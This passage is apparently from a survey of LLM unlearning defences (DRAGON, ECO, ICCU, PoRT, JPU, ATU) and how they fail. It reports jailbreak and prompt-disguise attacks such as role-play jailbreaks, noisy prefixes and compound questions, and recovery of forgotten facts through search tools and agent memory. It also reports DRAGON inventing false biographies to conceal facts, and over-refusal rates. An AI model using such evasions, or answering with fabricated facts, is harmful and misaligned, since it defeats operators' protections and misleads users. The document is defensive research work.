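When DRAGON detects a target, a second model writes reasoning instructions for that question. For personal data, this second model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 1,000 questions paired with instructions from GPT-4o. The system puts the instructions before the question, along with a relevant policy such as a rule on privacy.

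For TOFU, DRAGON also adds an invented biography and tells the model to answer from it. One TOFU author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, has a father who is a florist and a mother who is a game developer. With DRAGON, the model answered that the parents were a respected writer and a dedicated police officer. This hides the fact without revealing that anything is hidden, but it would be a strange way to treat a real person who had asked for privacy. On WPU, the benchmark about real people, made-up life stories count as failures. On other models, DRAGON produced plain refusals or empty answers.

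The tailored instructions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP biology score from 32.9% to 26.2%, which is close to chance, while its MMLU score stayed at 68.0%. But the model could not reason before answering the WMDP questions, because Wang and colleagues only checked which of the four answer letters had the highest probability as the next token. The extra text in the prompt was enough to change that letter. A separate score for written refusals rose from 0.567 to 0.921 with the instructions, which is better evidence that they work in practice.

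On TOFU, it's less clear that the reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues use a "deviation score", which combines the ROUGE-L scores on the two sets of questions:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{R_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - R_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

They treat lower values as better. These are the results with 20 authors to forget:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Deviation score |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.8 |
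| Retrained without the 20 authors | 39.7 |
| Instruction added after detection | 38.7 |
| DRAGON without reasoning instructions | 39.9 |
| DRAGON with a fixed reasoning template | 33.1 |
| DRAGON | 26.5 |

The retrained model scores 39.7 because it still repeats words from the question and sometimes guesses well. DRAGON's score is much lower, which is an advantage if the operator only wants to hide the facts. If the aim is to imitate a model that never learned them, the version without reasoning comes closest on this measure.

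*GUARD* (2025) has that second aim and describes a method that detects the target and restricts the model while it generates an answer. On Llama-2-7B, the ROUGE-L score on the forgotten authors was 0.391, compared with 0.408 for the retrained model. The score on other authors was exactly the same as before unlearning, so the detector probably flagged none of those questions.

### What happens after a miss

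If the detector in DRAGON or ECO misses a question, the model receives it unaltered and answers normally. Neither design checks the answer, so the detector's miss rate largely determines how much leaks.

Wang and colleagues compared how many of the forget questions three detectors recognised:

| Detector | TOFU, 20 authors (%) | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
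| ECO's classifier | 100.0 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 92.2 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| DRAGON | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 96.7 |

ECO's classifier was perfect on TOFU, where it had trained on the test questions, but missed about a fifth of the WMDP questions, which it had not seen. Three of ECO's four authors also worked on DRAGON, so they presumably knew how to set ECO up. However, if ECO missed 15.8% of the biology questions, Zephyr-7B should have scored about 31% with it, but a summary on the website Papernotes of the PoRT paper by Chen and colleagues gives 24.7%. The DRAGON and PoRT teams may have trained the classifier differently.

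DRAGON's detector still worked well when Wang and colleagues reworded the questions. With 20 TOFU authors, it recognised all the paraphrases, all the questions cut down to keywords, and all those placed inside a well-known role-play jailbreak. Spelling mistakes lowered the recognition rate to 97%, and mixing four languages lowered it to 88%. But the language test translated the author's name, which is easier to handle than a question entirely in another language. None of these tests deliberately replaced the name with a description.

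On WMDP, the role-play jailbreak succeeded 76.4% of the time against the unprotected Zephyr-7B, 71.2% after RMU, and 16.9% with the complete DRAGON system. DRAGON is a large improvement, though about one attempt in six still succeeded.

False alarms depended heavily on the kind of question. The WMDP detector flagged 0.8% of MMLU questions, but its classifier was trained on questions from MMLU. It flagged about 5% of everyday instructions from Alpaca and about 11% of short factual questions from SimpleQA. A false alarm in DRAGON doesn't always lead to a refusal, because the model still receives the question and may determine that the policy doesn't apply.

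### Refusal rules written from the requests

ICCU, by Pan and Wang, replaces the stored questions with written rules. When a request to forget arrives, the system forms the rules in four steps:

1. Turn each question in the request into an embedding.
2. Group similar embeddings into clusters, and record the centre of each.
3. Show a language model some questions from one cluster, and ask it for a rule that matches them but not questions from other clusters.
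4. Store the rule with the cluster's centre, and delete the questions.

One of the rules from WMDP biology covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents". New unlearning requests only add rules, and an operator can cancel an unlearning request by deleting its rules.

For a new question, the system measures the distance to the nearest centre. If the distance is above a set limit, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, a language model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether any of them applies. Pan and Wang set the limit so that it includes 95% of the questions in a request. With only one request, the model would therefore answer about 5% of the questions that produced the rules. Later requests can raise the limit but not lower it.

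Adding new rules seems to do little harm to earlier ones. Pan and Wang ran 20 requests to forget five TOFU authors each, which produced 400 rules. The refusal rate for each earlier request changed by at most two percentage points, and the system wrongly refused 2% to 5% of questions about authors it should remember.

The rules work on questions with different wording but similar content. These are the results for Llama-3-8B after requests covering 20 TOFU authors:

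| Version of the question | About forgotten authors, refused (%) | About other authors, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5 | 0.6 |
| Paraphrased | 94.0 | 1.4 |
| French | 93.8 | 1.8 |
| Portuguese | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 94.5 | 4.9 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| Jailbreak that cancels earlier rules | 95.0 | 0.9 |

ICCU does far better on translated questions than the trained classifier that missed most Portuguese and Russian ones. Pan and Wang credit the multilingual embedding model, which places a translated question close to the original.

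We still don't know whether the rules cover questions that connect to the target in a new way, because the table uses the original questions in different forms. On WMDP, the requests appear to have contained the same questions that Pan and Wang later used as the test, so the refusal rates of 93% to 97% on Llama-3-8B mostly measure recognition of familiar questions. DRAGON and ECO had only synthetic questions to work with on WMDP, which is a harder test.

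ICCU also relies mainly on the embeddings to detect questions it should refuse. When Pan and Wang removed the rules and refused every question within the distance limit, ICCU recognised slightly more of the WMDP questions in all three subjects. In chemistry it refused 99.3%, compared with 93.4% with the rules. The rules mainly reduced false alarms, from 5.0% to 3.1% of MMLU questions. If an indirect question is too far from every centre, the language model never checks it against a rule that might have covered it.

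### Judging the draft answer

PoRT (post judgment and multi-round thinking) judges an answer after the model has written it. Chen and colleagues built it after finding that filters that check the question were easy to fool. It has three modules, according to Papernotes.

The first module cleans the question. It searches a library of worked examples for the three most similar to the user's message and puts them in a few-shot prompt. The model then removes irrelevant text, splits a compound question into parts, and drafts an answer to each. If someone asked for the capital of Portugal and the author of *The Tin Harbour* in one message, the module would produce two question-answer pairs, with the answers "Lisbon" and "Marta Oliveira".

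The second module is a trained classifier that takes each question and its draft answer as input. It predicts whether the pair is acceptable and estimates its confidence. If the confidence is below 0.97, it returns no verdict.

The third has the model rewrite any answer that the classifier rejected or could not classify confidently. The new answer goes back to the classifier, and this repeats until every answer passes. The model then combines the answers into one reply. In the example, "Lisbon" would pass at once, and only the other answer would need rewriting.

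Judging the question and draft answer together should help with indirect questions, because the draft often contains the name that the question leaves out. It may also help when neither names the target. For example, Kim and colleagues ask about the job of a Taiwanese author's father. The answer, "civil engineer", doesn't identify her on its own, but a classifier trained on facts about her might recognise the combination. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both the question and the answer for the same reason.

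The classifier may still miss a connection that was absent from its training data, and if it accepts a revealing pair with high confidence, nothing else checks that pair. Joint judgement also doesn't stop a user from combining answers from separate conversations. Chen and colleagues' two main attacks don't test indirect questions, so the expected benefit is still supported mostly by argument.

### Two attacks on question filters

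Chen and colleagues' first attack adds meaningless text or a misleading instruction before the question. The second hides a harmful question among harmless ones. They tested both against ECO and other methods.

According to Papernotes, a noisy prefix raised ECO's "forget probability" on TOFU from 0.0018 to 0.8055. Forget probability appears to be the probability the model assigns to the answer it should have forgotten, so the prefix removed most of the protection. The increase is about 450-fold, so the 1,150-fold worst case that Chen and colleagues report must have started from a lower value.

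Under compound questions, ECO's WMDP accuracy rose to 67.0%, while PoRT's stayed near 25%. On TOFU, PoRT's overall forgetting score fell by less than 1.51% under attack and remained above 0.83.

Papernotes also gives the results of removing parts of PoRT. The test used 20 TOFU authors and noisy prefixes, and higher scores are better in both columns:

| Version | Forgetting | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
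| Model trained without the 20 authors | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| PoRT | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Without cleaning | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Without rewriting | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Judging only the question | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The last row supports joint judgement. When the classifier saw only the question, the system leaked more and was much less useful, probably because it blocked harmless questions. Removing the rewriting step lowered the forgetting score even more than removing cleaning did, although cleaning is the key to PoRT's robustness according to the summary. This is unsurprising, because a rejected answer still does harm if nothing replaces it.

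The cleaning module strips prefixes and splits compound questions, which are the attacks used in this test, so it should do well here, particularly if its library contains similar examples. DRAGON and ICCU would have been harder to beat than ECO, but none of the papers on the three 2026 designs compares its design with either of the others.

The extra work is small if most questions are harmless. Let $t$ be the time for the first pass, $p$ the share of harmless questions, and $r$ the classifier's accuracy. If one rewrite is always enough, the expected time is

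$$(2 - pr)\,t$$

This is about $1.10\,t$ with $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.995$, and about $1.006\,t$ if only one question in a thousand concerns a target. The measured times were 6.56% and 0.91% longer than ECO's in these two situations. But a user who keeps attacking can force repeated rewrites, so the added time grows during an attack.

### The four designs compared

| | ECO | DRAGON | ICCU | PoRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
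| Text it inspects | Question | Question | Question | Cleaned question and draft answer |
| Training | Question classifier and corruption strength | Question classifier and the model that writes instructions | None, beyond a ready-made embedding model | Classifier for question–answer pairs |
| Extra model calls | Small classifier each time | Embedding and small classifier each time; one instruction-writing call after a detection | Embedding each time; one rule check if the question is close to a target | Longer first call and a classifier each time; rewrites when needed |
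| Rewording tested | Prefixes and compound questions, by Chen and colleagues | Paraphrases, typing errors, translated names, role-play | Paraphrases, full translations, role-play, cancelled instructions | Prefixes and compound questions |
| Cost on harmless questions | MMLU unchanged at 58.9% on Zephyr-7B | MMLU unchanged at 68.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but 11% of SimpleQA flagged | 3.1% of MMLU refused on Llama-3-8B | MMLU unchanged at 58.9% on Zephyr-7B |

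ICCU has a version that checks the rules and drafts the answer in one call, which avoids the separate check.

Some published retain scores make the systems look worse than they are. After all the unlearning requests, ICCU refused 7.5% of the retain questions in TOFU's smallest test, and DRAGON's detector flagged 9.1%. That test has only two authors to forget, but both systems had probably stored all 20 by then. The other 18 account for 360 of the 3,960 retain questions, or 9.1%, which matches the share DRAGON flagged. In the largest test, where those 18 authors belong to the forget set, the figures fell to 0.6% for ICCU and about 0.1% for DRAGON.

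### Where a few-shot prompt remains

PoRT depends most directly on a few-shot prompt. The examples in its library show the model which parts of a message to remove and where to split it. They may not cover a new kind of disguise, such as a question that makes no sense outside the story it is part of. The operator can add an example once somebody notices the attack, but until then the classifier may have to judge a badly cleaned question. The model also reads the user's text in the same prompt as the examples, so that text can counteract them.

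ICCU writes its rules using examples, so it can produce a rule about a target's name instead of one about revealing answers. The prompt's instructions to aim for high precision and avoid matching other clusters probably encourage a narrow rule. An operator can read the rule and widen it, but the distance limit would still apply.

DRAGON fine-tunes its instruction-writing model on about 1,000 worked examples instead of putting examples in the prompt, which should make the model less sensitive to any single one. When Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 without fine-tuning to write the instructions, the share of forgotten answers fell from 98% to 88% with two authors to forget, but only from 100% to 99% with 20.

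ECO has no few-shot prompt either, but its classifier faces a similar ambiguity. In TOFU's smallest test, the classifier learns the target from 40 questions about two authors, and nearly all the questions include an author's name. A classifier that had learned only the two names would score almost perfectly on those questions.

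## How far the robustness claims can be trusted

Most of the methods described so far have scores for how well they resist rewording or jailbreaks. These scores are hard to compare because the tests range from three questions per type of attack to thousands of hours of attempts by people competing for a reward.

### What a robustness claim has to specify

"This system resists jailbreaks" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the users, the number of attempts they get, the judge who decides whether an answer leaks, and the share of harmless questions that the system may refuse. Let $A$ be the strategies available to the users, $n$ the number of attempts, and $J(y_i)$ the judge's verdict on the $i$-th answer, with 1 for a leak and 0 for a safe answer. The claim is that

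$$\max_{a \in A}\ \Pr\big[J(y_i) = 1 \text{ for some } i \le n \mid a\big] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \le \eta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of a leak, $F$ is the share of harmless questions that the system refuses, and $\eta$ is the limit on that share. The formula takes the maximum over strategies because users can choose whichever one works best.

Changing any one of these choices can reverse the verdict. Take an invented guardrail that hides the novelist Marta Oliveira. It leaks on 0.1% of direct questions and 2% of indirect ones, and it refuses 0.5% of harmless questions. Suppose the operator will accept a 5% chance of a leak and a 1% rate of wrong refusals:

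| What the claim covers | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 0.1% chance of a leak | Pass |
| 100 direct questions | 9.5% chance of a leak | Fail |
| One indirect question | 2% chance of a leak | Pass |
| 10 indirect questions | 18.3% chance of a leak | Fail |
| One indirect question, with a stricter judge who finds three times as many leaks | 6% chance of a leak | Fail |
| One direct question, with wrong refusals limited to 0.1% | 0.5% of harmless questions refused | Fail |

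The choice of judge is a practical problem because most researchers use a language model. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind PoRT, had two people and three language models score the same 72 responses for leaks and needless refusals. The two people gave the same score to 71 of them. The models matched the agreed human score in only 26%, 42% and 64% of cases, and the largest model was not the most accurate.

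Xu and colleagues set similar conditions for a claim of removal and add two more. The claim must hold for every route by which the information could reach a user, and at every later time it covers. They also want researchers to choose the thresholds before testing. If any test is missing, the claim is unsupported, even if the system passed the others.

### Small leak rates and repeated attempts

If each attempt leaks with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ attempts is

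$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at the 35th, and reaches about 87% after 100. A user with a simple script could make 100 attempts in a few minutes.

To keep the chance of any leak over 100 attempts below 5%, a system can leak on at most about 0.05% of attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 5,800 test attempts with no leaks. TOFU's largest forget set has only 400 questions. A system that leaked on none of them could still have a leak rate of up to 0.75%, which would give a user a 53% chance of getting at least one leak in 100 attempts.

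Real attempts aren't independent, and the true figure can be higher or lower. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating the question achieves nothing. Leaks may also be concentrated on certain targets. If half of the targets leak in 4% of attempts and the others never do, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts on a random target produce a leak only about 49% of the time. But users can learn from refusals and improve their questions, and Lei and colleagues found that one successful question made a model more likely to answer the next.

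### Why the worst run matters

Models often give different answers to the same question, so researchers run each question several times and choose which result to report. Reporting the best run, as Sanyal and Mandal did for ALU, hides more leaks as the number of runs increases. If a question leaks in 20% of runs and a researcher runs it ten times, the best run will be safe unless all ten leak, which happens about once in ten million times. The chance that at least one run leaks is 89%, which is also the chance that a user with ten tries gets the fact. A defender should report the worst run because a leak can't be undone.

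A worst-run score means little without the number of runs, because more runs make any imperfect system look worse. More runs also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false leak in 100 safe answers, so someone should check the flagged answers by hand.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, make the worst case part of their definition of forgetting. They study agents, which here means models that can use tools and keep a memory between conversations. The recoverability of the forgotten facts is

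$$\text{Rec}_f = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S_f(x; c, \alpha)\big]$$

where $c$ is the set-up, such as the model alone or with memory, $\alpha$ is a permitted user strategy, and $S_f$ measures how much of the forgotten answer to question $x$ comes back. The supremum picks the most damaging combination of set-up and strategy. But the formula still averages over questions, so a system could meet a low threshold while leaking one particular fact every time. That would be a poor result for the person whose fact it was.

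### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of questions, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees how the defence responds and adjusts. Nearly all the unlearning methods described so far have had only static tests:

| Defence | Questions or attacks in the test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| ICUL | Forgotten items in their original wording | Static |
| Instruction and filters from Thaker and colleagues | Ordinary benchmark questions | Static |
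| ECO | Questions similar to its training questions | Static |
| ALU | Indirect questions, jailbreak prompts, translations, long runs of examples | Static |
| AegisLLM | Published jailbreak benchmark | Static |
| DRAGON | Rewordings, spelling mistakes, mixed languages, a known role-play jailbreak | Static |
| ICCU | Paraphrases, translations, known jailbreaks | Static |
| PoRT | Noisy prefixes, compound questions | Static |
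| Both versions of Constitutional Classifiers | Attempts by people who could react to refusals | Adaptive |

Some researchers use the word "adaptive" more loosely, as Lei and colleagues do for their fixed list of disguised questions.

Published defences have often done much worse once attackers adapted to them. Static tests, which use a fixed list of questions, are still useful because other researchers can repeat them. A failure is conclusive evidence that the defence can be broken, but a pass shows only that the system handles the questions on that list.

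### Whether changing the weights does better

Despite these weaknesses, Thaker and colleagues argue that nobody has conclusively shown fine-tuning a model's weights to be better than prompts or filters at preventing people from recovering "unlearned" data. They regard fine-tuned forgetting as brittle, acknowledge that filters can be brittle too, and conclude that nobody has shown either approach to meet legal requirements.

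*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a more recent safety paper from a different team than DRAGON's, supports part of this argument. The researchers studied a model that had been fine-tuned with an earlier method, Eraser, to forget harmful knowledge. They compared the parameters that mattered most for direct harmful requests with those that mattered most for successful jailbreaks. The two groups barely overlapped in the middle layers, but in the later layers the jailbreaks' paths through the network converged with those of the direct requests. Eraser had apparently blocked one path to the harmful answer and left others open.

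Their repair, JPU (jailbreak path unlearning), works in repeated rounds:

1. Take prompts from a pool of known kinds of attack and keep those that the current model fails to refuse. Add variations of them.
2. Trace the connections that contribute most to the harmful answers and little to ordinary ones.
3. Retrain those connections so that the model refuses, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its general ability.

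The main test used 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six attack methods. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Method | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 21.15 | 16.43 |
| Eraser | 14.76 | 15.90 |
| CKU, the best earlier method | 8.15 | 14.10 |
| JPU | 4.44 | 12.20 |

JPU also reduced wrong refusals of harmless requests, from 28.8% to 22.4% on Llama-2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% on Llama-3. When Wang and colleagues instead retrained the same number of randomly chosen parameters, attacks succeeded nearly as often as on the original model, which is good evidence that it matters which parameters are retrained.

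However, JPU only modestly improves Llama-3's robustness against a user who can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 83% without unlearning and 73% with JPU. The results may also overstate JPU's robustness, because its training requests came from the same set of 50 harmful requests that the main test used. JPU adapts to attacks during training, but the test uses a fixed collection of prompts.

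### Forgotten facts that return after harmless training

Unlearning by changing a model's weights has another weakness, called benign relearning, in which the model starts giving the forgotten answers again after it is fine-tuned on harmless data that doesn't contain them. Earlier researchers thought this happened mainly when the new data was about a related topic.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. They first re-examined the BLUR benchmark, which had compared training sets of different sizes after one pass through each, so the larger sets got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and reported the highest recovery at any step, most of the advantage of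 training on related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

They then ran a more controlled experiment on TOFU. They made a Llama-2-7B model forget ten authors, and tested it with questions that describe an author and ask for the full name. They compared two kinds of further training:

- The topical set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born.
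- The similar-form set asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

They measured the similarity in form between two sentences as

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the similar-form set and 0.23 for the topical set.

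The similar-form set restored more of the forgotten names than the topical set did with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the topical set restored none of the names even after many training steps, while the similar-form set restored some after only a few. This is surprising because only the topical questions include the forgotten authors' names. The names must still have been in the weights, so these methods had at least partly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

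As a fix, Yoon and colleagues also propose paraphrasing the forget questions into many different forms before unlearning. They report that this consistently reduced relearning and made the model forget faster. The same advice applies to the examples in a multi-shot prompt.

A user who only sends questions through an API can't cause relearning, but a developer could cause it by accident in a routine update. This is one reason to state how long a robustness claim holds.

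### Users who have the weights

Weight changes have one clear advantage over prompts and filters: they still apply when someone downloads the model. A person who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the operator's prompt and filters. If those are the only protection, all the model's knowledge is immediately available.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used the weight-changing method NPO to make Qwen-3-8B forget facts about famous people. The model's score on those facts, measured by ROUGE-L recall, fell from 58.2 to 28.3. Someone who downloads the altered model would have to do further work to raise the score. If they had the original model with a forgetting prompt instead, they could get back to 58.2 by deleting the prompt.

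Thaker and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if the original weights are already in circulation. But if a developer changes the weights before the first release, nobody outside the company has the originals. In that case, changing the weights is the only one of these approaches that offers any protection.

The strongest protection is to train the model without the data. Harmless fine-tuning can't bring back a fact the model never learned, although the user may be able to find it elsewhere.

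### Forgotten facts that return through search

A model with a search engine can look up a fact even after unlearning has completely removed it. Chen and colleagues tested this with four unlearning methods that change the model's weights, using RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. They gave the models web search, Wikipedia search and a local database of short biographies. They also ran the agent with its tools turned off to separate the effect of the tools from that of the agent software.

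These are the scores for Qwen-3-4B on the facts it was supposed to forget, where lower is better:

| Version | Model alone | Agent without tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| After NPO and ATU | – | 45.1 | 47.5 |

After NPO, the agent software raised the score by only 1.2 points, and the tools added another 22.8. The effect was even stronger on the larger Qwen-3-8B, where the unlearned model scored 86.0 with tools, almost the same as the original model's 86.7.

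Their fix, agentic tool unlearning (ATU), trains the unlearned model in a simulated environment with tools. A language model scores everything the unlearned model does. A safe refusal adds 1 point. Searching for the forgotten fact subtracts half a point even if the search fails, and revealing the fact subtracts 2 points. The unlearned model also earns rewards on separate questions for useful answers and normal tool use, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything or stop using tools.

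ATU removed most of the effect of the tools, but its score of 47.5 depends on several choices. Chen and colleagues trained the system with three judges and got 47.5, 53.1 and 60.0, so the main result is the lowest, and best, of the three. ATU also lowered the score on related facts that the model should keep, from 60.6 to 55.8. In a small test of 19 questions, all about one person and none used in training, ATU reduced the score from 52.6 to 36.8.

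They also added five kinds of instruction that forced the agent to search or to copy what it found. With ATU, the average score over the five was 50.6, about 3 points higher than without the instructions. But the worst score was 59.6, about 12 points higher, and a user would choose that instruction. This is also a static test because the five instructions are fixed, although the researchers call them adaptive.

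Whether such a lookup counts as a failure depends on the reason for forgetting. A company that must not reproduce a copyrighted book has a problem wherever its agent finds the text. Making a model withhold hazardous knowledge achieves less when anyone can find that knowledge with the same search engine. Chen and colleagues are concerned with cases where the model's provider has to keep something hidden but can't control which tools other companies connect to the model. They don't treat every answer with a cited source as a failure.

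An operator who runs the whole system is in a better position because it can restrict the tools, check what they return, or filter the final answer. An output filter works the same way whether the fact came from the weights or from a web page. A filter on the question gives less protection, because an innocent question can lead the agent to a page about the target. None of these experiments tested a forgetting prompt, but such a prompt would probably be weakened too, since each page the agent reads adds text that competes with the operator's instruction.

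### Forgotten facts that return through memory

Many agents also save notes and summaries of past conversations, which creates a loop that *Agentic Unlearning* calls backflow. If the model's weights still hold a deleted fact, the model can write it into the agent's memory again. If the fact remains in memory, the agent can retrieve it for an answer, and later training on those conversations can put it back into the weights.

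The proposed solution deletes information from both memory and the model's weights, starting with memory. It blocks the deleted entries from future searches, then checks a record of which summaries and notes came from them. It removes notes that depend only on deleted entries and keeps those that have other sources. Then it fine-tunes the model so that its predictions on the forgotten questions resemble those of a randomly initialised model, which has not been trained.

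The researchers tested this with a medical model and 100 exam questions to forget. Retrieval of the forgotten entries fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy from memory on the forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14%. For the agent as a whole, they compared the two parts of the method:

| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions (%) | Accuracy on unseen questions (%) | Membership inference (0.5 = guessing) |
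|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Memory deletion only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weight changes only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

Changing the weights accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, while adding memory deletion mainly made it harder to tell which questions the model had trained on. But 73.0% is a strange result for successful forgetting, because an agent that had never seen the 100 questions should do about as well on them as on other unseen questions, where accuracy is over 90%. The much lower score shows that the model treats the forgotten questions differently. The table also doesn't measure how often the loop occurs, and the direct evidence for backflow is a single case study.

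Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on TOFU, used three weight-changing methods to make each model forget ten authors, and then tested the models as agents with a memory, a search tool over saved web pages, or both. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the reference answer.

Memory raised the score on the forgotten authors in five of the six cases. The largest increase was on Qwen3-8B after unlearning with KL minimisation, where the score rose from 16.8 to 30.1 with memory, and to 36.9 with both memory and search. KL minimisation had the lowest score of the three methods when the model worked alone but the highest in the complete agent, so a developer who tested only the model would have chosen the worst method for the agent.

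Lin and colleagues' conclusion that memory restored the forgotten facts is less certain, because they also state that the memory contained no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the agent may have picked up the style of TOFU's answers from entries about other authors, which would increase the number of words it shared with those answers without revealing a forgotten fact.

The search tool made the agents perform worse overall, so their lower score on the forgotten authors isn't evidence of better forgetting. The average score fell from 29.7 to 12.9 on the forgotten authors and from 34.9 to 17.3 on the other authors, and Qwen3-8B with search gave an empty answer to between 24% and 58% of questions. This result doesn't conflict with the much higher recovery that Chen and colleagues found, because an agent has to be able to use a search tool to recover anything with it.

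*Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts to help an agent forget when its owner can't change the model's weights. The method deletes the relevant memories, then adds a prompt that steers the agent away from what it is supposed to forget, because the agent could otherwise acquire the memories again. A separate model, trained on prompts that worked and prompts that failed, turns each request to forget into a suitable prompt.

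Ye and colleagues report that an adversary who questioned the agent and watched its behaviour could not infer what it had forgotten. But two of their goals are in tension. They want the agent to behave as if it never had the information, but they also want it to have zero probability of going to a place it has forgotten. A delivery drone that had never learned about a restricted site would sometimes fly over it by chance, so a drone that always avoids the site reveals its location to anyone who watches for long enough.
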